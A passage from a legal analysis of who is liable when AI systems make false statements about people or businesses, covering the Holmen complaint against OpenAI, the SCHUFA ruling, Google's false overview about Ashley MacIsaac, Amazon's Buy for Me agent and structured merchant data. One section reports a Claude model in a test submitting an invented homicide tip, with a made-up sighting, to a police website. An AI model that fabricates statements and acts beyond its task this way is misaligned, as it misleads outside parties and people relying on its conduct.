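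Errors are also harder to correct in a language model than in a credit bureau's database, where the bureau can find the wrong entry and change it. The model has no entry for Holmen and forms each answer from billions of numerical settings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that ChatGPT stopped making the accusation after an update that let it search the internet when users ask about a person. noyb and Holmen still worry that the false information remains in the model. Searching gives the model real pages to use where it would otherwise invent a biography, but the model can still confuse one person with another, as happened to the Aachen doctor.

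noyb had objected in advance to Ireland's handling the complaint. It argued that OpenAI's Irish office, opened in September 2023, had no control over the model and probably served to escape stricter regulators. Ireland's authority took the lead anyway. According to noyb's case page, the complaint was still pending a year and eight months after it was filed. The Aachen doctor got a court order in less than four weeks. A complaint to a regulator costs little and can lead to changes that protect everybody, but somebody who is about to lose a job needs the faster procedure.

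### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score about a person is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score (case C-634/21). The case arose after a bank refused somebody a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA revealed the score and the general principle behind it but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court rejected this argument, which an AI agent's operator could also make about its user.

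Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only under certain conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. The Court wanted to close a gap in which the bank could not explain a calculation it did not know, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if the bank had been the only one to make a decision.

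The same gap exists with AI agents. An employer may know only that the agent advised against an applicant, while the operator says the employer was free to ignore the advice. If the employer routinely follows the agent's advice, the applicant has a good argument under the ruling that the operator made the decision. The argument is weaker if the employer reads the agent's sources and sometimes disagrees with the agent, because the agent's description is then only one factor in the decision.

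Applicants still have to show that somebody relied on the score. In *Kein Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung durch Bonitätsbewertung* (LG Traunstein, 2024), a claimant challenged a credit score but could not name a decision in which it had been decisive, and the Bavarian court found no violation of Article 22 of the GDPR. An American who receives the rejection notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires has written evidence of that reliance.

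### Companies and casual questions

Neither the American Act nor the GDPR would help caterer A if it is a company, because the Act protects consumers and the GDPR protects natural persons. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore refuse to name its subscribers to Greenmoss, although a credit bureau must tell individuals which parties recently received reports on them. A caterer who trades alone under her own name is better off in Europe, where a false report that inspectors closed her kitchen is personal data about her. She can demand its correction without proving that she lost a customer.

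This line made more sense when the main danger was a secret file on somebody's private life. A company has no private life, and a large one has lawyers and a press office. But a caterer with four employees probably has no lawyers or press office, and a false report about its kitchen can put all four out of work. Giving every company the right to see and dispute what others say about it would also help bad ones, though. A restaurant with a hygiene problem could challenge each accurate report and keep the operator busy investigating. Agencies that report on individuals face the same abuse, and the Act lets them drop a dispute that they reasonably consider frivolous.

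Casual questions about people also fall outside the American Act. Somebody who asks an agent about a new neighbour or a date isn't deciding on a job, a loan or insurance, so the answer is not a consumer report, however much damage it does. The GDPR is wider here, because it exempts people who use personal data for purely private purposes but not the company that provides them with the means to do so. OpenAI therefore has to keep ChatGPT's answer accurate even when a Norwegian is only asking privately about a neighbour.

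An employer would have to show a rejected cook the report on him, but it has no such duty to a catering company that it drops because of an agent's summary. If the summary is false, the general law of liability determines whether the employer owes the company anything for acting on it.

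## A cancelled concert: the user who acts on a false summary

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because it believed a Google AI Overview that wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac sued Google, but the First Nation had decided to cancel. Someone who drops a supplier because of an AI agent's false summary is in much the same position as the First Nation.

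In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls the chief telling him he could not come because of his "past criminal convictions". He had no such convictions. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), his statement of claim alleged that community members had complained after seeing overviews about a sentence for "sexual assault and internet luring" and 20 years on a sex offender registry. iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* reports that he later learned the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

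The First Nation apologised publicly for the harm to MacIsaac's "reputation and livelihood". Google Canada said it uses such mistakes "to improve our systems". Whether Google also apologised is unclear. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that MacIsaac said it had, but he alleged in his statement of claim, quoted by the Canadian radio station CKOM, that Google had offered neither an apology nor a full retraction.

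MacIsaac filed the suit in Ontario in February 2026, seeking 1.5 million Canadian dollars. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he ended it on 29 July without a public explanation. No court had tested his allegations, and the withdrawal is not evidence for either side, since a claimant may drop a case because of a settlement, the cost or doubts about winning.

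### What Google owed MacIsaac

Canadian defamation law outside Quebec favours claimants more than American law does. MacIsaac would have had to show that the words damaged his reputation, that they referred to him and that somebody else received them. He would not have had to prove that they were false or that Google had been careless. Google would have had to establish a defence.

Google could have denied that it published anything. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page does not count as publishing its contents, as long as the link itself does not repeat or endorse them. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told the National Post that Google would struggle to rely on this ruling because an overview is a summary that Google itself publishes. The Munich court reasoned the same way, and the argument is strong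 when the linked articles are about a different man.

Earlier in 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay $1.5 million to a businessman because it had kept listing a page that falsely described him as a convicted child molester, even after he proved that he had no such conviction. Winkler expects the decision to have little influence elsewhere, because it depends on Quebec's Civil Code. The decision would also have been of limited use to MacIsaac, who learned of the overview only when he lost the concert and so could not have warned Google beforehand.

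MacIsaac also argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of its text, meaning that other people would predictably repeat it. If he was right, Google remained responsible after community members passed the accusation on, and those members could have been liable too. The argument fits the facts, since someone who reads that a performer is a sex offender can be expected to tell the organiser.

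By May 2026, overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and a search for the other man's offences produced a warning about the mix-up. The next organiser will probably not make the same mistake, but anyone who looks up MacIsaac may still come across the accusation.

### What the organiser owed him

If the two sides had already agreed on a date and a fee, the First Nation probably broke a contract. A false belief does not normally release a party from an agreement if the belief came from somewhere other than the other party. MacIsaac could have claimed his fee, less whatever he saved or earned by not playing. Some contracts let an organiser cancel if a performer has a criminal conviction, but a mistaken belief that he has one is not enough unless the wording is broader.

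It is uncertain whether MacIsaac had a contract. Godin writes in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that MacIsaac had offered to headline the concert before the band council, the First Nation's government, cancelled his appearance. Caterer A had no contract with the user. Customers who have not yet hired anyone are free to choose another firm for a mistaken reason, provided they do not break discrimination law.

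The user may also be liable for repeating the accusation, because the law generally holds people responsible for defamatory statements they repeat. Having read the statement on Google is no defence. The chief's message to MacIsaac was not publication if only MacIsaac received it, but the residents who complained to the council did pass the accusation on.

They would probably have had a defence called qualified privilege, which protects honest statements between people who have a legitimate interest in the subject. Residents have such an interest in who performs at a community concert, and the council needs to hear their concerns. But the defence does not normally cover public internet posts, and a speaker who acts out of malice loses it. A user is therefore fairly safe telling a colleague that inspectors closed caterer A, but not writing it in a public review.

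MacIsaac might also have called the council negligent. The accusation was extremely serious, the council could reach him, and a short conversation might have cleared up the mistake. But courts rarely make people pay for carelessness that costs a stranger only money. If customers owed a duty of care to every firm they rejected, they would have to research a firm before turning down its quote. American employers must show applicants a background report before rejecting them because of it, but Congress created that duty by statute. A court is unlikely to create a similar one for concert organisers.

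Users take on more risk when an agent acts for them. Suppose the council had asked an agent to vet its performers, and the agent had emailed MacIsaac to cancel. He could not have known whether a person had approved the message, and a court would probably have treated it as the council's own. If the agent had also told ticket holders that he was a sex offender, the accusation would have gone out in the council's name before anybody there had read it. Not knowing would be a weak excuse, because the council had given the agent an email account without asking to approve what it sent.

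### Terms of service that make the user check

Operators' terms put the duty to check on the user. That duty includes "using human review as appropriate" in OpenAI's terms. Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy", and warns that a false answer can look accurate because it is detailed. It also makes users responsible for "all Actions", meaning the steps its AI takes on their behalf. Loyal Agents, an April 2026 comparison of AI companies' consumer terms, describes xAI's approach as less direct, relying on clauses such as a liability cap and a statement that people use the service at their own risk.

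The duty to confirm makes more sense for a summary than for an action. Users can check a summary before they act on it, but once the agent has booked the rival caterer, it is too late to check. They can comply only by making the agent ask before it acts, which gives them back some of the work they wanted to avoid.

OpenAI's ban on using output to make decisions about people extends to "other important decisions", so it would arguably cover a council that used ChatGPT to decide whether to cancel a musician's concert. It might not protect caterer A, because the clause refers to "a person" and caterer A may be a company.

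None of these terms bind MacIsaac or caterer A, because a contract can impose duties only on the parties who agreed to it. If a haulage firm and its customer agree that the customer will pay for accidents, a cyclist injured by the firm's lorry can still sue the firm. The agreement affects only whether the firm can then recover the money from its customer.

The terms can still matter as evidence. An operator can use them to argue that readers knew not to trust the text, as OpenAI did against Walters. They can also help the third party. A user looks careless if they agreed to check a claim and did not. An operator that forbids users from basing decisions about people on its output has shown that it expected them to do so, and would struggle to argue that a lost job or booking was unforeseeable.

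Terms of service also affect who ultimately pays. If a performer won damages from an organiser that had relied on ChatGPT, OpenAI's standard liability cap could leave the organiser to pay nearly all of them. But Loyal Agents points out that an operator that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties towards its customers even if the model's developer accepts none.

### Whether users check

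Most users probably do not check as the terms require. Pew reported in July 2025 that Google users hardly ever click the links inside AI summaries. This is only rough evidence, because people can also check a claim with a second search or a phone call, and the finding covers all kinds of searches, many of them trivial. Someone about to cancel a contract has more reason to be careful than someone looking up an actor's age.

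Even so, people do not always check when a lot is at stake. Frederick Riehl did check the accusation against Walters, but one of Wolf River's customers cancelled a large contract even though the chief executive had explained the mistake. In Sipekne'katik, several residents and then the council accepted the accusation. The council may have taken the number of complaints as confirmation, although all the complaints came from Google's overviews. These cases are a biased sample, because a reader who discovers the mistake in time usually causes no loss and no lawsuit.

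Agents also make checking less likely when they rule options out. A user who has asked for a caterer will look at the firm the agent recommends, and may read its reviews or call it, but hardly anybody will research the eleven firms the agent rejected. Even a careful user is therefore more likely to discover a mistake that favours the chosen firm than one that counts against a rejected firm.

It would be unfair to hold users responsible for errors they had no practical way to notice. But sometimes the user can find out more than the operator. The council could ask MacIsaac about his past, while Google had only web pages. This is a good reason to expect users to ask before they cancel an existing agreement, but it does not excuse an operator whose own sources name somebody else.

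### When only software reads the statement

An agent might not tell the user its reasons. Suppose it mistakenly records that caterer A has closed, when it was caterer B, then removes caterer A from its list and reports only that it has booked another caterer. The false statement is then in the agent's working notes, and no human has read it.

The operator can argue that it has published nothing. Defamation law protects a firm's standing with other people, and a program's notes do not change what anybody thinks of caterer A. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in a footnote to its judgment on TransUnion's terrorism warnings. The claimants had argued that TransUnion published the warnings to the vendors that printed and posted its letters, but the Court replied that such claims generally require evidence that somebody read the document rather than merely processed it. The operator can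 also point out that its own system both wrote and used the note, so the statement never reached anyone else.

Caterer A's best reply is that the law requires publication because a statement that reaches nobody does no harm, and that this statement lost it a booking. It can also argue that telling the agent counts as telling the user, since the agent can already bind the user to a contract.

The operator still has the better argument under existing law. Contract law protects a seller who relies on what a buyer appears to have agreed to, so it can treat a program's message as the buyer's even if the buyer never saw it. But reputation consists of what people think. A court that accepted caterer A's reply would be using defamation law to compensate a lost sale that involved no loss of reputation. That may be desirable, but it would be a large change for a court to make without legislation.

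The operator's position is weaker if its agent sends the statement to another company's agent. A user's agent might ask a review site's agent about local caterers and receive the answer that inspectors closed caterer A. If the user's agent shows the answer to the user, a human has read it, and the review site could have foreseen that. MacIsaac's argument about republication would then help caterer A sue the review site as well. But if the user's agent leaves out caterer A without telling the user, still no human has read the statement.

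Other claims do not close this gap for companies. Injurious falsehood also requires publication, and courts are reluctant to compensate a stranger's purely financial loss in negligence. European data protection law, which the court applied to SCHUFA's scores, does not require a human reader, but it protects only individuals.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An agent can also make a false statement to an outsider without its user knowing. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

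Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the incident. The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not from submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

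The tip named no suspect, so it probably defamed nobody. If the model had added a name, it would have linked a real person to a killing. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. If software marked it as spam, possibly no human read it until Anthropic reported it in October. In that case, a person named in the tip might have had no defamation claim. That would be reasonable while the tip went unread and did no harm, but much less reasonable if police software had used it to decide whom to investigate.

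Anthropic was both operator and user in this test, so it had no customer to blame. If a customer had set the same task, Anthropic's terms would have made the customer responsible for the submission. That is partly fair, because letting an agent fill in forms on random websites is an obvious risk. But Anthropic trained the model, and Bot Mutiny reports that even Anthropic failed to anticipate the problem when it wrote its own restrictions, so an ordinary customer would hardly have done better.

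Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The police could not have traced the anonymous tip to an AI model by reading it, and only Anthropic's records connected the two.

### How caterer A could find out

MacIsaac learned of the overview because the concert was already planned and the chief gave him a reason for cancelling. A firm that an agent rejects at the start gets no such explanation. Caterer A can ask the agent about its own business, but it may get a different answer from the one the customer got. Even a false answer would prove only what the agent told caterer A, a point that Google raised against Starbuck. The test is still worth doing because a false answer would give caterer A a specific error to report.

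The operator may have a record of what its agent wrote, but the caterer would usually need a court order to see it, and to get one it would have to show some reason to think it has a claim. The record can also reveal what a customer privately asked, so a court would have to weigh the customer's privacy against the caterer's need for evidence.

Often the only sign of a false summary will be a fall in bookings, which can have many causes. MacIsaac wondered whether the false accusation had also led to the cancellation of a concert in Mexico earlier in 2025, iNFOnews reports, but he could only speculate. A shop that an agent buys from has more information, because it receives an order.

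## Amazon's Buy for Me: an agent that lists shops without asking them

Angie Chua founded the Californian stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016 and has deliberately stayed off Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed a run of unusual orders from email addresses at buyforme.amazon, many for products that had sold out or that she no longer offered. Amazon was showing her catalogue to its customers without having asked her, and its AI agent was buying from her shop for them, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026).

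When an agent wrongly rejects a firm, the firm loses a sale. Amazon's agent instead brought Chua unsolicited sales from customers who had read a listing she didn't write. When the listing was wrong, she had to refund the customer.

### From Amazon's app to the shop's checkout

Amazon introduced Buy for Me in 2025. When customers search for a brand in the shopping app, Amazon may add a separate group of results from other shops' websites, under the heading "Shop brand sites directly". Some of these results link to the brand's own site, an option called Shop Direct. Others have a Buy for Me button. When a customer taps it, an AI agent places the order on the brand's site using the customer's encrypted payment and delivery details, so the customer never leaves Amazon. The shop then sends the goods as it would for any other order.

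Amazon tells sellers that the descriptions, pictures, prices and ratings come from their own websites and that it refreshes them regularly. It also says it "may modify these for display". A listing can therefore be wrong because Amazon's copy is out of date or because Amazon changed it.

*Why some independent brands are upset with Amazon's new 'Buy for Me'* (2026) reports that the feature grew from 65,000 products to more than 500,000 by November 2025. If one listing in a hundred contained a mistake, more than 5,000 products would be affected.

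### What the shop owners found

One of Chua's vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photograph of a pair of trousers, which she has never sold. The picture's source is unclear. Chua called it a random stock image. Value Added Resource's *Amazon's "Buy for Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes an Instagram post in which her company accused Amazon of using AI images. Amazon says it does not generate AI images of a brand's products.

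Four other owners told Modern Retail similar stories. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing shop Mochi Kids in Salt Lake City, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon only after seeing Chua's video. By then she had received about 16 orders through the feature since November and had shipped some without realising where they came from. The artist Emi Moon found her whole catalogue there, including gift cards.

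Sammy Gorin, who sells paper goods in New York, worried about a larger expense. She keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where shops must submit a certificate to buy without sales tax. Yet she managed to buy a product from her wholesale site through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe tax she had never collected, and her retail customers might ask why they pay more.

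The stationer Sarah Burzio did not mind Amazon listing her products at first. "We were getting customers," she says in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). Then people complained because Amazon's automatically generated listings contained mismatches. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* reports that some customers bought one item on Amazon while the shop received an order for a different or cheaper one. The orders often came through proxy email addresses, which made it harder for the shop to talk to the customer and find out what the listing had shown.

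Chua's survey of affected businesses drew 145 responses. The respondents volunteered, many presumably after seeing her video, so the survey shows that she was not alone but is weak evidence of how common errors are. It also counts businesses that objected to being listed at all, even if the listing was accurate.

Amazon responded that it is testing programmes that help customers discover brands and businesses reach new customers, and that it has received positive feedback. Businesses can opt out by emailing branddirect@amazon.com, and Amazon says it removes them promptly. Amazon took down Chua's products after she emailed, but she says that "shell" listings remained, with jumbled titles made of keywords from her original listings. She feared that they would draw searches away from her website.

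Amazon made a major move to expand the programme a couple of months after the protest, according to *Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs*, by Ecommerce Badassery's consultant. Chua consulted an intellectual property lawyer, but no court appears to have ruled on the feature.

### One wrong listing, from order to refund

Suppose a shop sells a single notebook for $24, and Amazon's listing shows a set of three at that price. A customer taps Buy for Me, and the agent orders one notebook from the shop. The notebook costs the shop $8 to make, postage is $5, the card company keeps a $1 processing fee even after a refund, and the shop's payment provider charges $15 for each dispute the shop loses. These figures are invented but realistic for a small shop.

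| What happens | Customer | Shop | Amazon | Card issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop notices the problem and cancels before posting | Waits, then gets $24 back | Loses $1 and some time | Pays nothing | Processes a refund |
| The shop posts the notebook, then refunds the customer, who keeps it | Gets $24 back but no set of three | Loses $14 | Pays nothing | Processes a refund |
| The customer disputes the charge and wins | Gets $24 back after a delay | Loses $29 | Pays nothing | Spends staff time on the dispute |
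| The customer disputes the charge and loses | Has paid $24 for something they did not want | Keeps the sale but spends time on its defence | Pays nothing | Spends staff time on the dispute |

The shop did nothing wrong in any of these cases. It received an order for one notebook and sent one notebook. Amazon wrote the false listing but had no payment to refund or stock to lose. Amazon may lose some of the customer's trust, but a customer who opens a parcel with the shop's name on it may well blame the shop.

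Most shops will refund the money anyway, because a $14 refund costs less than a dispute or a bad review. That makes the cost easy to overlook. No single order is worth a lawyer's letter, and unless somebody sends the shop a picture of the listing, it cannot easily tell whether Amazon made a mistake or the customer changed their mind.

A shop loses less on an order for something out of stock, because it has nothing to post. Chua cancelled and refunded several such orders. The customer may lose more, for example if the notebook was a birthday present and the cancellation arrives two days before the party.

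### When the customer asks the card company for the money

Card networks let a customer reclaim a payment if the goods were "not as described", usually after trying to settle the matter with the merchant. American law gives credit card holders a similar right when a seller does not deliver goods as agreed. Both rules work well if the merchant wrote the description. With Buy for Me, the customer and the shop can both be telling the truth when the customer produces a screenshot from Amazon showing three notebooks and the shop produces its own web page showing one.

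If the card issuer believes the customer, the shop pays for Amazon's mistake; otherwise, the customer does. The issuer can't charge Amazon in an ordinary dispute of this kind, because the shop took the payment.

The customer could instead say that they never authorised buying a single notebook. This argument is weak because the customer gave Amazon the card details and pressed the button. Under American credit card rules, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when someone's own words or conduct reasonably lead another party to believe that an agent may act for them. A shop that receives a complete order with valid card details has good reason to believe that the agent may act for the customer.

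A fairer procedure would let the issuer or the shop pass the loss to the company whose agent wrote the listing. Sellers who join Amazon's marketplace have a contract that settles who pays for what, but Chua had none, so she would have to base a claim against Amazon on the general law.

### Do Amazon's words bind the shop?

The customer might argue that Amazon was selling on the shop's behalf, so the shop owes them three notebooks. This too depends on apparent authority, but here the customer's belief has to come from something the shop did. Even if a customer sincerely thinks that every brand in Amazon's app has an arrangement with Amazon, that belief doesn't bind a shop that never said or did anything to suggest one. Otherwise anybody could commit a business to a bargain by pretending to represent it.

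The shop's position becomes less clear once it knows about the feature and keeps filling orders. Silence does not normally count as agreement. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his if he heard no more about it, and the court held that there was no sale. But courts make exceptions for people who knowingly take the benefit of an arrangement they could easily have refused. Burzio's first reaction was to welcome the customers and not ask questions, which was natural but could later have been used against her.

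Even then, the shop would have accepted only what it knew about. If an owner fills an order for one notebook without seeing that the listing pictured three, she has not approved the picture. Stewart cancelled every Buy for Me order after discovering the source, which makes it harder to argue that she accepted the listings, though she also gave up the sales.

### A false suggestion of partnership

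Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the American trade mark statute, prohibits a business from using a name commercially in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether the name's owner is connected with the business or has approved what it does. Several merchants said that Amazon's listings could pass for ordinary Amazon product pages and suggest that the brand sold there directly. That impression alone harms some shops. One independent label that supplies Mochi Kids forbids its stockists to sell on Amazon. When it found its products there, it contacted Stewart, who had to persuade it that she had not broken their agreement.

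That episode would help Stewart in court, because evidence of real confusion is often hard to find. But the label was a business partner, and a court would care more about whether shoppers were confused.

Amazon has two good replies. First, American law allows a company to use a brand's name to identify the brand's genuine goods, as long as it does not suggest that the brand endorses the company. Second, the listings state that the products come from other brands. In *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015), a watchmaker that did not sell on Amazon sued because a search for its watches brought up its competitors' watches. A federal appeals court ruled for Amazon, reasoning that clear labels made confusion unlikely.

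The labels in that case showed shoppers who had made each watch, which was all they needed to know. A label such as "Shop brand sites directly" also shows who makes the notebook, but not whether the brand has agreed to the arrangement, and some shoppers will assume it has. A survey could settle how shoppers read the label, and a shop that sued would be wise to commission one before relying on the resemblance between two web pages.

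A shop has a better claim over a wrong picture than over an unwanted listing. The permission to name genuine goods hardly covers a photograph of trousers that the shop has never sold. The Lanham Act also prohibits advertising that misrepresents the nature or qualities of "another person's goods", and the shop need not prove that the advertiser knew of the error. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a business can bring this claim if the false advertising harmed its reputation or sales. The misstatement must also matter to buyers. A picture of trousers on a sticker listing may be too absurd to mislead anyone, but showing three notebooks instead of one would plainly affect the decision to buy.

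Caterer A could try the same claim if an agent's false report lost it a booking. The caterer would struggle to show that a private answer to one user is advertising, while Amazon's product listings are much closer to the kind of advertising the statute covers.

Amazon could not use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, against the trade mark claim, because the law does not cover intellectual property claims. Its protection against other claims would depend largely on where the error came from. The shop supplied the false information if its own page still offered a discontinued sticker, but Amazon helped to create the content if it added the picture or rewrote the text. AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a newsletter, similarly argues that Amazon can't use the usual marketplace defence of blaming the seller when its own system wrote the description.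 That argument is persuasive for listings Amazon altered, but it doesn't extend to accurate copies of a shop's mistake.

### Britain: the business answers for its agent as for an employee

Under consumer law, the question is who misled the customer, which is simpler than whether the shop gave its approval. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in March 2026, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The guidance asks businesses to test their agents, have people check the results regularly, and correct problems quickly.

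Under this approach, Amazon would be responsible to a British customer for a false Buy for Me listing, just as if a member of its staff had typed it. The shop would not be responsible for Amazon's agent, because it neither used the agent nor engaged anyone to provide it. The shop would still have its ordinary duties as a seller, so the customer could complain to it if the notebook fell apart.

The CMA gives the example of a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals. It says the results should be accurate and match what the customer asked for, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, which data it used, any limitations and any links with suppliers. By the same reasoning, a service that copies listings from other websites should tell customers that it did so and that the details may be out of date. It should arguably also say that the shop has not agreed to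 take part, since customers may otherwise assume that the shop is a partner and has checked the listing.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper the CMA published the same day, describes an imaginary agent that shops and switches contracts for its user. It proposes safeguards including audit logs, mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. A log of what the customer saw and what the agent ordered would quickly resolve the notebook dispute.

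The CMA has since dealt with a real product, Meta's personal agent Muse. It discussed the agent's terms with Meta for several weeks before the British launch on 24 November, and Meta changed them to make them fairer to consumers. At the launch, the CMA (2026) said that an agent's terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Its statement does not list the changes, but the CMA acted before anybody had lost money under the contract, which no court can do for Chua.

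Guidance is not legislation, and a court could read the law differently. The guidance also directly protects only the consumer, although the shop is innocent too. The CMA can fine a business and may be able to make it compensate consumers, but a shop that has refunded its customers can't receive that compensation because it is not a consumer. The shop benefits only if the threat of a fine makes Amazon's listings more accurate.

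### Silence or prior agreement

Amazon treats a shop as willing until it objects, and there is a serious case for doing so. Search engines have always listed websites without asking, and few people would want a web search limited to businesses that had agreed to be listed. A small shop may never hear that it can apply, and open listing can bring it customers it could not afford to reach through advertising. Shoppers also get more choice. If Amazon listed only brands that applied, the best-organised companies, which are seldom small, would appear first.

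The comparison with search is weaker when an agent buys something. A search engine sends customers to the shop's own page, where they can see the current price, stock and conditions and catch any mistake in the search result. A Buy for Me customer decides based on Amazon's copy of the listing. Shop Direct customers can still check the shop's page because they follow a link and buy there. It would be reasonable to let Amazon list and link to public products without permission but require an agreement before its agent completes a purchase. Shoppers would keep most of the benefit, though buying would take a few more taps.

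An opt-out also helps only owners who know their shops are listed. Chua learned of the feature from strange orders, and Stewart from a stranger's video, weeks after her first sale through it. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Twin Cities small business owners say Amazon’s AI lists their products* (2026) describes a goldsmith, Emily Johnson, who deliberately keeps her jewellery off Amazon and was surprised to find it there in January. If Amazon had emailed each shop a link to refuse before listing it, owners would have had a real chance to say no, and Amazon could still have counted silence as consent.

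Amazon lists shops without asking them, but it objects when outside agents use its own store without permission. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users, citing computer fraud laws and security risks. It said that outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Amazon removes any shop that asks, so it could argue that it follows this principle itself. But Amazon has the staff to notice an uninvited agent and the lawyers to stop it, while Chelsea Ward, another stationery seller, told Modern Retail that businesses like hers have "such little room to punch back".

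Some shops may already have objected without knowing it. Shopify, whose software runs many of these shops, has added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorised scraping. A shop could argue that Amazon should have treated this policy as an objection. Amazon could answer that a software company's standard text doesn't show what a particular owner wants, and that many owners would welcome the orders. Amazon could settle the question by asking each owner. The owner could then also mark wholesale pages as off limits and supply the shop's own stock and product data, so that Amazon had less need to copy or guess.

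## Product feeds and machine-readable profiles: the described party speaks for itself

Amazon's agent worked from its own copies of other shops' websites. A shop can instead publish a self-declaration, a description of itself that software can read directly, with its prices, returns policy or company number. The shop can then hardly blame an agent for repeating a false price it published, and the agent's operator has little excuse for misreporting a correct one.

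### Five formats and their uptake

The oldest format is schema.org markup, a shared vocabulary for labelling facts in a web page's code, usually as JSON-LD. Google began reading company-wide return policies in this form in June 2024 (*Adding markup support for organization-level return policies*, 2024). AI services have been slower to use it, and none of the three that Chen and colleagues tested did.

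A product feed is a file that a shop sends straight to a platform, with one row for each product. OpenAI's feeds are part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard it developed with the payment company Stripe. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires the price, the stock status, the seller's name and eight other details. OpenAI's *Get Started* recommends uploading the whole feed once a day and sending changes in between, but only approved partners can take part. Shops that use Shopify's software don't need to apply, because Shopify already passes their product data to ChatGPT. Alhena's *ChatGPT Shopping Product Feed*, a software vendor's guide, says OpenAI shifted its focus in March 2026 to helping users find products, which they then usually buy on the merchant's own site.

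*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and its partners launched in January 2026. Connecting fifty shopping assistants to fifty retailers one by one would take 2,500 connections, PPC Land explains. Under UCP, each business publishes one profile that every assistant can read. The sample profile in the specification (UCP, 2026) lists the functions the shop supports, such as checkout and discounts, and its payment methods. It contains no prices or return terms, so an agent can learn from it how to buy from the shop but little about what the shop sells. UCP is on by default for all Shopify stores, according to Lumar's *UCP profile*, a vendor's adoption tracker. Google is gradually introducing it to other merchants in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol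 in Merchant Center*.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card with its name, its skills and the address where other agents can reach it. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). But Lumar's *A2A agent card* found no public website that publishes a card, so an agent looking for a caterer is unlikely to find one that has a card.

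The simplest format is llms.txt, a text file that summarises a website for language models and links to its main pages. Linehan (2026) found in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* that 28% of 137,210 domains published one, but that 97% of the files received no requests in May 2026. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that 68% of 584,107 files came from templates, mostly those of website builders and plugins, so many owners have probably never read their own file.

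### A return policy, from record to refund

Suppose a stationery shop takes back unused goods by post within 60 days, free of charge. Its schema.org record might look like this one, which is adapted from the example in Google's *Merchant return policy (MerchantReturnPolicy) structured data*. In a working record, several of the values would be full web addresses.

```json
{
  "@type": "OnlineStore",
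  "name": "Example Stationery",
  "vatID": "FR12345678901",
  "hasMerchantReturnPolicy": {
    "@type": "MerchantReturnPolicy",
    "applicableCountry": ["DE", "AT", "CH"],
    "returnPolicyCategory": "MerchantReturnFiniteReturnWindow",
    "merchantReturnDays": 60,
    "itemCondition": "NewCondition",
    "returnMethod": "ReturnByMail",
    "returnFees": "FreeReturn",
    "refundType": "FullRefund"
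  }
}
```

A customer in Vienna asks an agent for a notebook that her sister can return if she doesn't like it. The agent reads the JSON-LD in the page's code and finds that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, which Google counts from the day of delivery. It checks that Austria is on the list, tells the customer that she can return the notebook free of charge within that time, and orders it. The sister writes her name on the first page and then decides that she prefers lined paper. The shop refuses the return because the notebook is no longer new.

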